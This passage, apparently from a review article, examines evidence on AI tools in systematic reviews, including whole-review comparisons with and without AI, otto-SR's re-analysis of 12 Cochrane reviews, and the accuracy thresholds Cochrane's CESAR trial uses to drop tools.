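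Experiments on AI explanations have had mixed results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which is an argument for showing them the source passages. It also reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025) describes a field experiment on screening innovations. People who engaged more deeply with the AI's recommendations to reject a proposal overruled them more often, especially when the AI gave written reasons, but this improves decisions only when the AI is wrong.

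The RobotReviewer study tested highlighted passages with experienced reviewers, but always together with a suggested rating. A team that wants reviewers to form their own judgement could show the passages and hide the rating, though Macnamara's concern would still apply.

**Planted errors** would let a review team measure how often its checkers catch the AI's mistakes. Beck and colleagues suggest placing manipulated items throughout a task, but they did not test whether this keeps people alert. A team could label 20 records known to be relevant as AI exclusions and count how many the checker reverses. A checker who reverses 16 has accepted 20% of the wrong exclusions. At that rate, if the AI misses 10% of relevant studies, the review would lose about 2% of all relevant studies.

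Twenty records give only a rough estimate. The exact 95% confidence interval for that 20% is about 6% to 44%, so the review could lose between 0.6% and 4.4% of its relevant studies. The planted records also need to resemble those the AI misses, because a checker will catch a wrongly excluded trial more easily when it is obviously relevant than when its abstract is vague.

**Rewards for accuracy** have been tested more directly, with conflicting results. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, rewards for correct answers and penalties for wrong ones led people to follow the AI less and answer more accurately, though they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. The bonus may have been too small to motivate people, particularly if they doubted they could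 win it, and no reward would help someone who did not understand the definitions.

Who checks the AI's output may matter more than the reward. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias, though the sample was small. Beck and colleagues also propose having one group judge whether the AI's values are correct and another fix the ones marked as wrong, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by reporting an error. They have not yet tested this.

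## Whole reviews done with and without AI

An AI tool can do well on every task in a review and still leave the review with a wrong answer, because mistakes in one step carry into the next. A trial wrongly rejected at screening never has its data extracted, and errors in extraction go into the meta-analysis. Other mistakes are harmless. In the thoracic surgery test, the models missed 16 of 113 studies, but the pooled results were similar without them. Researchers have to finish a review both with and without AI to find out whether its mistakes change the conclusions, and few have done so.

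### How one mistake changes a result

Suppose the acupuncture review includes five trials, each with a standard error of 0.4 points on the nausea scale. Real acupuncture changes the score by −0.1, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.7 points compared with sham, with negative numbers meaning less nausea. Because the standard errors are equal, the pooled result is a simple average.

| Trials in the meta-analysis | Pooled difference | 95% confidence interval |
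|---|---|---|
| All five | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.05 |
| The −0.1 trial missing | −0.48 | −0.87 to −0.08 |
| The −0.7 trial missing | −0.33 | −0.72 to 0.07 |
| The −0.7 trial entered as +0.7 | −0.12 | −0.47 to 0.23 |

With all five trials, the result is statistically significant (the interval excludes zero). Missing either trial lowers recall to 80%, but the result becomes non-significant only if the −0.7 trial is missed. Swapping the two groups in that trial distorts the result more than leaving the trial out, although an extraction test would count the swap as one wrong item among hundreds.

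A change in statistical significance can also seem more serious than it is. Without the −0.7 trial, the estimate moves only from −0.40 to −0.33, and the two intervals largely overlap. A guideline panel that looked only at significance would reverse its conclusion, even though the whole interval would show only slightly weaker evidence for acupuncture.

### One researcher with AI and one without

The UK government comparison was an early attempt to do a whole review both with and without AI. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, which the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, carried out with two government departments between January and March 2024. Both reviews addressed an economic question, how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. Both were rapid reviews, which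 cover the main research within a few weeks and do not try to find everything.

Two junior researchers, both with about two years at BIT, wrote one review each. They worked separately from the same briefing, criteria and templates. One searched with Google and Google Scholar and did the rest by hand. The other found papers with Elicit and Consensus, used Claude 2 to screen and summarise them, and drafted text with Claude 2 and ChatGPT 4.

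| Phase | Human-only, hours | AI-assisted, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for candidate papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selection | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis of each paper | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time than the one done without AI, and nearly all of the saving came from summarising papers and writing them up. Selecting papers took longer with AI, probably because the researcher working without it had already read more of each paper while scanning. The first two phases together took 33 hours without AI and 30 hours with it, including four hours spent choosing the tools.

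The first draft took 63.5 hours with AI and 99.5 without, a saving of 36%. But senior staff judged the AI-assisted draft weaker. They found its writing stilted and repetitive, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". It also presented each paper's findings in isolation, while the human-only draft explained how they fitted together. The extra revision took about a quarter of the 36 hours saved.

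Several of these readers were more suspicious of the AI-assisted text. They said it felt different to read a review when they knew a person could explain every decision in it. Because they knew which review was AI-assisted, the label may have caused some of their suspicion.

The two reviews cited 20 and 22 studies, but only four studies appeared in both. The AI-assisted review cited more studies focused on the UK (11, compared with 4) and more from before 2010 (8, compared with 1). Egan and colleagues think the search tools and the researchers' own judgement both contributed to these differences. When they put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no papers in common.

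The formula used earlier to estimate how many studies both sides missed gives 20 × 22 / 4, or about 110 relevant studies in total. If that is right, neither researcher cited more than a fifth of them. The estimate is very rough, because both were choosing the most useful papers rather than listing every relevant one. But it suggests that two people working without AI might also have chosen quite different studies.

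Despite this, the reviews reached fairly similar conclusions. Each described six ways technology affects growth, and BIT matched four of them by theme. Each made three recommendations, and BIT matched two. Some of these matches are loose, though. A minister could draw opposite lessons from the two findings under "cost barriers": the human-only review found that larger firms can more easily afford new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower costs for smaller firms.

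One pair of reviews is too few to separate the effect of AI from differences between the two researchers, or to calculate a confidence interval for the 23%. Egan and colleagues call the exercise a case study and suggest repeating it on many topics, or giving both researchers the same papers so that only the analysis and writing differ.

A later pilot covered more reviews but had no human-only versions for comparison. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot at K4DD, a programme that writes quick research summaries for the UK Foreign Office. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten researchers used AI tools on 19 pieces of work, 15 of them rapid evidence reviews. They rated the tools "ideal" for 4 pieces, "tolerable" for 1, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for 3.

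The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were getting to know a topic. In the final poll, the researchers gave them an average of 4 out of 5 for speed but only 2.9 for quality. The programme's questions are often about new or little-studied problems, which may partly explain the disappointment.

For legal and ethical reasons, K4DD told researchers in the pilot not to upload documents or have AI write the text of their reviews. In the UK government comparison, the time savings came from uploading papers for summary and from drafting with AI. The pilot therefore provides little evidence of how useful AI would be to a team that allowed both.

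Avis and colleagues also describe how quickly such findings can become outdated. Haman and Školník tested ChatGPT in 2023, found that two-thirds of the papers it listed did not exist, and advised against using it for research. Two years later, they repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research mode and strongly recommended it.

### What AI produces without expert direction

BIT also tested AI without a researcher. It gave ChatGPT 4, with a Consensus plug-in, one 350-word briefing on the same topic and asked for conclusions straight away. The answer was sensible but too general to act on. Medical tests of AI working alone were more detailed and found similar problems with the finished text.

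In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues (2025) started from their own published review of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They asked six LLMs to find the studies, extract the data and write the paper. They kept the prompts simple to imitate a team with no prompting experience. The table shows the results from April 2025.

| | Studies found, of 18 | Data entries fully correct, of 198 |
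|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13 | 90.9% |
| ChatGPT o4-mini-high | 9 | 50.0% |
| Grok 3 | 8 | not tested |
| Mistral Le Chat | 3 | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | no access to PubMed | 81.8% |

The researchers gave every model all 18 articles for the extraction task, including those it had failed to find. In a real review, Gemini would have had only the 13 it found (72%). If it had extracted data from those with the same 91% accuracy, its table would have contained about 66% of the correct entries. DeepSeek had the best extraction score, but it found only two studies, so it would have had almost nothing to extract.

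None of the models wrote an acceptable paper, even though the researchers supplied the articles, the finished tables and the figures. Five of the researchers compared each draft with their published review. They rated some titles as fully appropriate, but no other sections. Claude's draft was the best, with every section partly appropriate.

In this part of the test, a model's draft could lose marks for a sound discussion that differed from the published one. The scoring rules also conflict, because 70% agreement with the original made a section "appropriate", but a single wrong fact made it only "partially appropriate".

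Other results make even the successes less certain. Claude's share of correct entries fell from 92.4% in February to 81.8% in April, although the model and task were the same. Grok's extraction could not be scored because Grok found the published review online and returned that review's table. Gemini also searched the web, so it could have found some of its 13 studies in the same review.

The human reviewers spent about 50 hours on searching and screening, 4 on extraction and 30 on writing. The models finished the searching, screening and writing within 30 minutes, but a team would have had to look for the missing studies and rewrite the paper, so the time saved would have been less than the difference of nearly 80 hours.

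Zou, Kim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using two questions about liver disease (*Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, 2026). GPT-4o screened the abstracts, and OpenAI's o1 wrote ten complete drafts on each question from the selected articles. Both models date from 2024, although the paper came out in June 2026.

| | Carvedilol in cirrhosis | Anticoagulants for liver-vein clots |
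|---|---|---|
| Records screened | 703 | 370 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 93% (66–100%) | 86% (65–97%) |
| Specificity | 96% | 99% |
| Draft's score for the introduction | 91% | 91% |
| Draft's score for the methods | 74% | 80% |
| Draft's score for the results | 68% | 75% |
| Draft's score for the discussion | 52% | 65% |

The recall figures and their intervals are consistent with missing one study out of 14 and three out of 22, so the screening was less reliable than the paper's title implies. The drafts had more serious problems, including wrong sample sizes, effects and confidence intervals, missing key outcomes and sometimes findings that did not exist. The discussion sections were then based on these wrong results. Converting the articles' tables and figures into a more readable format beforehand did not help.

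The scores probably make the drafts look better than they were. A second copy of o1 graded them against PRISMA 2020, a checklist of what a review should report. Its grades agreed closely with a person's on ten of the drafts. But the checklist covers whether a draft reports an item such as a pooled effect, so a draft can score well even if the effect is wrong. The test also did not compare the drafts' pooled effects with those in the published reviews, which would have shown directly whether the errors changed the conclusions.

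The test of ISLaR 2.0 shows how losses build up when one system performs several steps in a row. *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance* tested the platform, which runs on GPT-4 Turbo, without human help on a new review of whether adult pneumococcal vaccines are cost-effective.

ISLaR's recall was 90% for abstracts and 91% for full articles, but the second figure excludes studies that it had already rejected or could not open. Overall, it kept 59 of the 70 studies that the human reviewers included, or 84%. When the reviewers checked again, they decided that ISLaR had been right to reject two of the 70, which would raise its overall recall to 87%.

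ISLaR then extracted data from 21 of the 59 studies. It was correct for 87.8% of the values in the text but only 48.3% of those in tables. It often took a number from the wrong cell or confused an economic model's assumptions with its results. In a review of cost-effectiveness, the main results are usually in tables, so these errors would directly affect the conclusions.

Human reviewers also made mistakes, and ISLaR correctly extracted ten values that all of them had marked as absent. The study did not pool the results or compare conclusions, so it cannot show whose errors mattered more. Merck, which makes pneumococcal vaccines, funded the work and employed most of the authors, and the company that built ISLaR employed another. The researchers still concluded that the platform was not ready to work without people.

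### AI under expert direction

An expert would normally correct the study list before extraction and the numbers before writing, so these failures do not show that AI-assisted reviews are bad. A fair test compares an AI directed by an expert with an ordinary team. *Comparing an Expert-in-the-Loop AI Workflow with Manual Systematic Literature Review*, which Weathers, Bathish and colleagues presented at ISPOR's conference in May 2026, made this comparison.

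Weathers and colleagues ran two workflows on the same literature. In one, AI did the work and people validated it in a structured way, while in the other, two people worked independently. All the reviewers first practised together so that they would apply the criteria in the same way. The researchers report that the AI-assisted workflow was about as accurate as the human-only one, missed little evidence, took much less time and required less mental effort.

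This is a good design, and better controlled than the UK government comparison because both workflows started from the same literature, although that means it did not test searching. But the conference abstract does not name the AI model, and it gives no figures, including the number of records, the recall of either workflow or the hours saved. "Comparable" could mean a difference of one percentage point or ten, so the result is weak evidence until the numbers are public.

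### otto-SR and the 12 Cochrane reviews

The boldest claims about AI and whole reviews concern otto-SR, a workflow from a project led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, a preprint by Cao and colleagues first posted in June 2025, compared it with people and then used it to redo published reviews. The project's web page, *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, lists GPT-4.1 for screening, o3-mini-high for extraction and Gemini 2.0 Flash for turning PDFs into structured text. The user uploads the search results, so a librarian still has to do the search.

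| | Test material | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening recall | 32,357 records from 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Screening specificity | the same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extraction accuracy | 4,495 items from 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

otto-SR missed far fewer relevant studies than the people did while rejecting almost the same share of irrelevant ones. For extraction, adjudicators who did not know the source of each answer corrected the original reviews' data before it served as the reference standard. This makes the comparison fairer than most.

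However, the human reviewers, who were graduate-level researchers, did rather poorly. They missed 18% of the relevant studies, while pairs of volunteers in the crowd trial missed about 3%. Their extraction accuracy was 79.7%, well below the 89% that human-only teams reached in Gartlehner and colleagues' six reviews. The screening tasks differed, since the crowd trial covered only abstracts and this test scored decisions against the lists left after full-text screening. Even so, a stronger human team might have narrowed the gap considerably.

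otto-SR's ratings of bias in randomised trials also agreed almost perfectly with the reference ratings, at 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Other models had scores of about 0.1 with the same Cochrane tool. Those scores were kappas, while Cao and colleagues used Gwet's AC2, which can give partial credit for near misses and stays high when most trials get the same rating. The two scores are therefore not comparable, and some of the difference may come from the choice of measure.

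The last part of the test comes closest to measuring whether AI changes a review's conclusions. Cao and colleagues ran otto-SR on all 12 reviews in one issue of the Cochrane reviews, with 146,276 records. It wrongly excluded a median of zero studies per review and found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Two people examined every disagreement and checked the screening and extraction before the researchers recalculated the main meta-analysis in each review.

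The result became statistically significant in two of the 12 reviews and lost significance in one. By this measure, a quarter of the conclusions changed, but with so few reviews, the exact 95% confidence interval for that share is about 5% to 57%.

The abstract does not give the size of the effects before and after, so some of these changes could be as slight as the one in the acupuncture example, where the interval only just crosses zero. The extra studies were also unevenly spread. The first version of the abstract reports a median of two per review, so at least 38 of the 50 must have come from half of the reviews.

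It is also unclear how much of the gain was due to AI. The test updated the reviews as well as repeating them, so some of the added studies may be newer than the original searches. Others may be borderline cases that the Cochrane authors had considered and rejected. The people who settled the disagreements may have known which studies the AI had proposed, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that this could have influenced them. Above all, no second human team redid the same 12 reviews, and a fresh team with the same records would probably have found some missed studies too.

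Even so, the result suggests that studies missed in human-only reviews can matter. If the added studies were eligible, three published Cochrane results would have looked different with a more complete search or more careful screening. An AI could help the original reviewers, without replacing them, by rereading the records they rejected and giving them a short list to reconsider.

The otto-SR preprint now makes more modest claims. The first version of its abstract said that otto-SR worked "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance", and that it had redone the 12 reviews in two days, equal to about 12 years of one person's work. The revised abstract drops these claims and adds that people verified the outputs. The two-day figure probably excludes the time they spent checking. Cao's conference abstract of May 2026 repeats the word "superhuman" and the comparison with 12 work-years.

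Sceptics urged caution about the work in June 2025, according to a *Nature* headline that Price (2025) reproduced on a library news site. UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, a page for health librarians, raises concerns about accuracy, transparency and rigour. Its author spoke to the developers in 2025 but could not assess the tool without access to it. According to the page, otto-SR was still unreleased in 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it would do as well on reviews its developers did not choose.

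### Newer systems

Most of these comparisons used models from 2024 or early 2025, and none used a model from late 2026. Newer papers mostly describe systems of AI agents that carry out a whole review, and they provide less evidence about how the systems' conclusions compare with people's.

*AutoSynthesis* (July 2026) goes further than otto-SR. The user supplies a question, and AI agents write the search strategy, retrieve and screen the papers, and extract the numbers. They convert the results to a common scale and pool them in a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between studies. A system like this removes the points where a person would normally catch a mistake, so a wrong number can pass into the pooled result. Good scores on the separate steps would not be enough, so its final estimates need testing too.

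In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a test for such systems from 422 meta-analyses, chosen from more than 34,000 articles in *Nature*'s family of journals. Each comes with its question, its eligibility criteria and the studies that the original reviewers included. The agents have to find those studies in a shared collection that also contains similar but ineligible ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that existing AI systems still fall short, and they analyse the stages separately to find out why. A test of this size could show how a system performs across many topics, unlike the single-review studies above, but it still treats the original reviewers' list as correct.

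*LUMEN* (2026), which presents an open-source system from June, makes a more limited claim. A complete run costs $19 to $29 and produces a starting point that researchers can check, "not a finished meta-analysis". It reports that dividing the work among several agents made screening worse but was essential for extraction. The best model for screening in one dataset was not the best in another, so a team cannot assume that the set-up from someone else's review will work as well in its own.

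Reviewers are already using newer models under human direction. For *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a September 2026 review of a vaccine given in pregnancy to protect infants, Claude Opus 4.8 removed duplicates, ranked the abstracts, checked screening and extraction decisions, calculated the meta-analyses and helped to draft the text. The human author made every decision about eligibility, data and risk of bias, and checked each one against the original articles. Nobody did the same review without Claude, so its effect on the result is unknown.

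## How accurate AI must be before reviewers rely on it

Reviewers have not agreed on how accurate an AI tool must be before they can rely on it, as Cochrane acknowledged in June 2026. This makes it hard to choose a tool. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce systematic reviews, health technology assessments or guidelines. The survey found that 89% had used an automation tool, but people often stopped using them. The biggest barrier was not knowing enough about how well a tool performed.

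A review team could require an AI tool to have near-perfect recall, to perform no worse than human reviewers, or to make only errors too small to change the review's conclusion. A tool can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Three possible standards

The argument for requiring near-perfect recall is that nobody can tell in advance whether a missed study matters. A fixed minimum, such as finding 95% of relevant studies, is also easy to state and does not drop when the human team is weak. But some human teams would not meet it, and most reviews include too few studies to show that a tool does.

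Comparing AI with people avoids holding a tool to a standard that its users don't meet. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract contain errors, most of them minor. If a tool makes fewer and less serious errors than people do, rejecting it would make reviews worse. But it is hard to choose which people to compare it with, because pairs of volunteers in the crowd trial missed far fewer studies than single volunteers. A widely used model could also repeat the same mistake in hundreds of reviews, whereas different human teams make different mistakes.

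Doctors and guideline panels mostly use a review's conclusion, so a reasonable test of an AI tool is whether its errors change that conclusion. A team can apply this test only if it also establishes the correct conclusion by another method. An error-prone tool may also pass by luck in a review with many similar trials, then fail badly in one with only three trials.

In the earlier acupuncture example, the tool found 47 of 50 relevant studies, or 94%.

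| Standard | Needed to pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect recall | 95% | Fail |
| As good as one volunteer | about 87% | Pass |
| As good as a pair of volunteers | about 97% | Fail |
| Same conclusion | depends on the three missed studies | Pass or fail |

Suppose 49 of the 50 trials are small and equally precise, and their average result is −0.40 points on the nausea scale. The other trial is large, showed no effect, and has a standard error one-seventh of theirs. With inverse-variance weights, it counts as much as the 49 small trials together, so the pooled result is −0.20. Missing three typical small trials would change the result only to about −0.19, but missing the large trial and two typical small ones would double it to −0.40.

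### How CESAR tests the tools

Cochrane's main test of AI tools, the Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review methods (CESAR), collects evidence on all three standards. It is an adaptive platform study, which means that several AI tools are compared with the same control, and researchers can drop a poor tool or add a new one without starting another study. The control is conventional human-only work, which Cochrane describes as "dual-human methods".

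Gartlehner's April 2026 slides, *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, describe a planned study that will compare human-only, AI-assisted and AI-only abstract screening, full-text screening and data extraction. The researchers will use 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews and allocate the tools by block randomisation, which keeps the groups similar in size. The study should take six to eight months.

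The researchers will measure:

- accuracy, including recall and precision
- stability, by running each AI-only task ten times in one day
- total time from the start of a task to a verified result
- usability, from a standard questionnaire and open questions
- the number and seriousness of errors, and their effects on the meta-analysis and on ratings of how certain the evidence is.

Timing the work until the result is verified should include the time spent checking, which many earlier studies left out. Ten runs in one day will show random variation, but not the kind of change that raised Copilot's recall between tests two months apart.

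The most valuable part of CESAR is that it traces how errors affect a review's conclusions. In *What makes Cochrane's new AI study innovative?*, Gartlehner calls it the first study that aims to quantify this effect. That claim is arguable, because otto-SR's developers had already recalculated the main results of 12 Cochrane reviews, but CESAR also includes new human-only work for comparison.

The results will still have limits. The reviews are a convenience sample, and the researchers describe their analysis as exploratory and descriptive. If each review uses only one of the two tools, each tool will be tested on only about five to eight reviews.

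### How Cochrane chose two tools from 48

Cochrane received 48 submissions and first removed tools that did not cover the right tasks, were not yet available, had never been evaluated or would cost too much to use widely. It scored the remaining 18 and sent the best nine to seven volunteers from its joint AI Methods Group. The group dropped two that had no public evaluation studies and ranked the other seven. The top two were Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, and the other five went on a reserve list.

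Cochrane also excluded tools that carry out several tasks with no human oversight. It had hoped to favour open-source tools, but only one was among the final seven, and it could not extract data.

The choice relied on information from the developers, so it is not evidence that the tools work well. The scoring included alignment with the RAISE guidance, on which Nested Knowledge scored highest, with 8 out of 10. Laser AI scored 6, below otto-SR, Elicit, ASReview and Loon Lens, which each scored 7, so other criteria must have counted in its favour. Cochrane says that selecting the tools is not an endorsement. It paid both developers a "minimum contribution" for taking part.

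Gartlehner, who leads CESAR, discloses as a conflict of interest that RTI International, where he works, has a partnership with Nested Knowledge and invested in the company in 2024. He reports no personal financial or non-financial relationship with either tool's developer. Random allocation and limits set in advance leave less room for bias, but someone still has to judge whether an error is major. It would help if that person did not know which tool had made it.

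Two review teams had begun training on the tools by spring 2026, and Cochrane planned interim analyses for mid-year. On 16 September, Cochrane (2026) still expected the findings "later in the year". The University for Continuing Education Krems, where Gartlehner also works, gives 30 November 2026 as the project's end date.

### When CESAR drops a tool

CESAR has two limits for each measure. A tool has clearly underperformed if its measured result falls short of the futility boundary. The stricter non-inferiority margin is the researchers' target. They drop a tool if even the most favorable end of its 95% confidence interval falls short of that margin.

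The April slides and Cochrane's June article give the same limits for screening and usability but different ones for extraction.

| | Futility boundary | Non-inferiority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Screening recall | 80% | 95% |
| Full-text screening specificity | 50% | 60% |
| Extraction recall, April | 90% | 98% |
| Extraction recall, June | 92% | 97% |
| Major extraction errors, April | 3% | 2.5% |
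| Major extraction errors, June | 3% | 2% |
| Usability score | 57 | 75 |

The margins are easier to meet than they look. A tool that found 17 of 20 relevant studies (85%) would have an exact confidence interval of about 62% to 97%, which includes 95%, so it would stay in the study. A tool that found 88 of 100 would have an interval of about 80% to 94% and would be dropped. The second tool's measured recall is higher, but the larger sample gives stronger evidence that its true recall is below 95%.

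An update may add too few new studies to show that a tool is mediocre, so such a tool could stay in CESAR. Staying in therefore does not show that a tool's recall is 95%. To show that, the tool would have to be tested on at least 59 relevant studies and miss none.

The screening limits come from a survey that Flemyng (2025) carried out for Cochrane, *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*. It was open to anyone with interest or experience in the subject and received 92 responses in June and July 2025. Gartlehner set the futility boundary at the 25th percentile of respondents' expectations and the margin at the 75th. About a quarter of respondents would therefore have accepted screening recall of 80% or less, while another quarter wanted 95% or more.

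A survey is a reasonable way to start when there is no agreed standard, but the answers are not very reliable. For searching, the survey's summary figures for expected precision were 70% to 72.5% for people alone and 75% to 80% with AI, but real human-written queries have a median precision of about 2%. Flemyng acknowledges that some respondents were confused about what precision and recall meant.

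### Would human reviewers pass?

Human-only work in earlier studies would not meet some of CESAR's limits. The table compares these limits with results from Gartlehner's six-review extraction study and the crowd trial of abstract screening.

| Human-only work | Result (95% confidence interval) | Futility boundary | Non-inferiority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction recall | 86.5% | Fail | Fail |
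| Major extraction errors | 2.7% (2.4–3.1%) | Pass | Unclear in April, fail in June |
| Screening recall, one person | 86.6% (80.6–91.2%) | Pass | Fail |
| Screening recall, two people | about 97% | Pass | Pass |

The April margin for major errors is unclear because the slides apply it to the upper end of the confidence interval, which is the optimistic end for recall but the pessimistic end for errors. The interval for human-only reviews is 2.4% to 3.1%, so they would meet a 2.5% margin at the lower end but not at the upper end. They would miss the June margin of 2% at either end.

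AI-assisted extraction did slightly better than human-only extraction in the six-review study, but its recall of 89.4% would also fail both versions of the futility boundary. CESAR could therefore drop a tool that improves on current practice. Its recall limits for extraction seem to reflect what people hope for rather than the 86.5% that review teams achieved.

The comparison is not exact, because CESAR may count data items differently and its human reviewers may do better than those in the earlier study. But CESAR will have its own human-only results, so the researchers can apply the same limits to people. If people also miss those limits, it would be hard to justify dropping a tool for missing them.

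The screening limits are more lenient. A tool with a measured recall of 82%, well below that of pairs of people, could be kept if it had been tested on few studies. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* cites a 2025 evaluation in which the company's whole workflow had a recall of more than 90% and reduced the time needed by about 85%. In CESAR, a recall of 90% would meet the lower limit, but with 200 relevant studies it would fail the higher one.

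### What Cochrane and RAISE allow

Cochrane lets its authors use any AI tool if they can justify it. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis across Cochrane*, set no minimum accuracy but ask authors for evidence that a tool is sound and suits their review.

Authors must also declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible or how certain the evidence is. They report the tool's name, version and date of use, what they used it for, why they trusted it, its limitations, and any interest they have in it. They generally do not need to declare help with spelling or grammar.

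RAISE, whose fourth version came out in March 2026, gives more detailed advice. The table combines the part of RAISE that Cochrane reproduces, Thomas and Hair's slides, and Nested Knowledge's summary. Nested Knowledge sells a tool that CESAR is testing, and it describes the summary as its own interpretation.

| Task | What RAISE recommends for LLMs |
|---|---|
| Forming the question, drafting the protocol | A person checks the output |
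| Exploring the literature | Acceptable |
| Writing the formal search | Only as a supplement |
| Screening | Validation within the review |
| Data extraction | Validation within the review |
| Risk-of-bias assessment | Validation within the review, as a supplement to human judgement |
| Combining results across studies | Not acceptable |
| Drafting text | A person checks the output |

The ban on combining results does not cover ordinary statistical software. An LLM may also write code for a meta-analysis if the reviewer knows enough to check it.

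Human verification typically means reading the whole output and correcting it if necessary, but after a successful validation, a team may use the tool's other answers without checking each one. RAISE gives performance comparable to humans' as an example of an acceptable standard, but doesn't specify a numerical threshold.

Cochrane's requirement for human oversight is weaker than it may sound, because it describes oversight as a conscious, justified decision to use AI and treats the requirement as met when review authors meet its other three expectations. *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, by Flemyng and Lenkewitz, gives the example of a review on climate change and health in which AI could make the screening decisions if it performed well enough. The software would have to flag disagreements and let people audit every decision.

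Authors should also consider rejecting a tool if its performance claims rest only on the developer's own studies, if nobody has published a validation in a relevant context, or if the developer can train models on uploaded material without letting users opt out. A team could not justify using Elicit solely by citing the 95% search recall from a test that Elicit's staff helped run.

### Validation within a review

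Suppose a team wants an LLM to replace one of its two abstract screeners. It might take these steps:

1. Decide in the protocol what recall is good enough and what to do if the tool falls short.
2. Write and adjust the prompt on one set of records.
3. Have two people screen a different, randomly chosen set without seeing the AI's answers.
4. Settle the disagreements, including any study that only the AI kept, and calculate the AI's recall.
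5. Use the tool on the remaining records only if it passes, and report the result.

Two people would have screened these records anyway, so most of the extra work is writing prompts and comparing answers. Finding enough relevant studies is harder. In the acupuncture search, a random sample of 500 of the 5,000 records would contain only about five relevant studies. If the AI found all five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its recall would run from about 48% to 100%. Even screening all 5,000 records could not show that recall is above 95%, because the search found only 50 relevant studies.

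A team updating an old review could also test the tool on the studies in the earlier version, but the model may have been trained on the answers. Flemyng and Lenkewitz compare relying on such a test to trusting a medical student who scored 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper more than one who scored 68% honestly.

Flemyng and colleagues let review authors justify using an AI tool partly with evidence from similar reviews. This partly solves the problem that a small sample cannot prove that recall is high, because the sample can still show whether the tool fails badly on the new topic.

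Extraction is easier to validate because each study supplies many items. The average in the six-review study was 148 items per study. At that rate, ten studies would give 1,480 answers to check, though answers from the same study are not independent.

### Too loose or too strict?

Sung and colleagues advise reviewers to keep reading every abstract, but under RAISE a team could skip some of that reading after a successful validation. Their advice implies that the RAISE rules are too loose. This caution is reasonable if the validation sample contains only five relevant studies. Human checking may also fail to catch the AI's errors, since people often accept its wrong suggestions.

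Others' conclusions point towards looser rules. Wang and colleagues, who measured human screening errors, thought an AI with similar error rates would be adequate. The developers of otto-SR reported that it did better than their human reviewers. A system such as AutoSynthesis, which also pools the results, would not meet RAISE's recommendations, because they do not allow an LLM to combine results across studies and they require each earlier step to be validated separately.

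Validation also takes up a larger share of the work in a small review than in a large one. A team with 300 abstracts may spend more time testing the tool than it would save by using it. The team then has a reason not to use AI, even if the tool would have found studies that its reviewers missed.

The risk of relying on AI is low in a rapid review where it can only restore records that a lone screener rejected, and higher in a full review where it replaces the second screener. Flemyng and colleagues ask teams to consider who will use the review and how much error those users can tolerate. A team could reasonably use a tool for a quick summary to plan new research even if that tool would be unsuitable for a treatment guideline.
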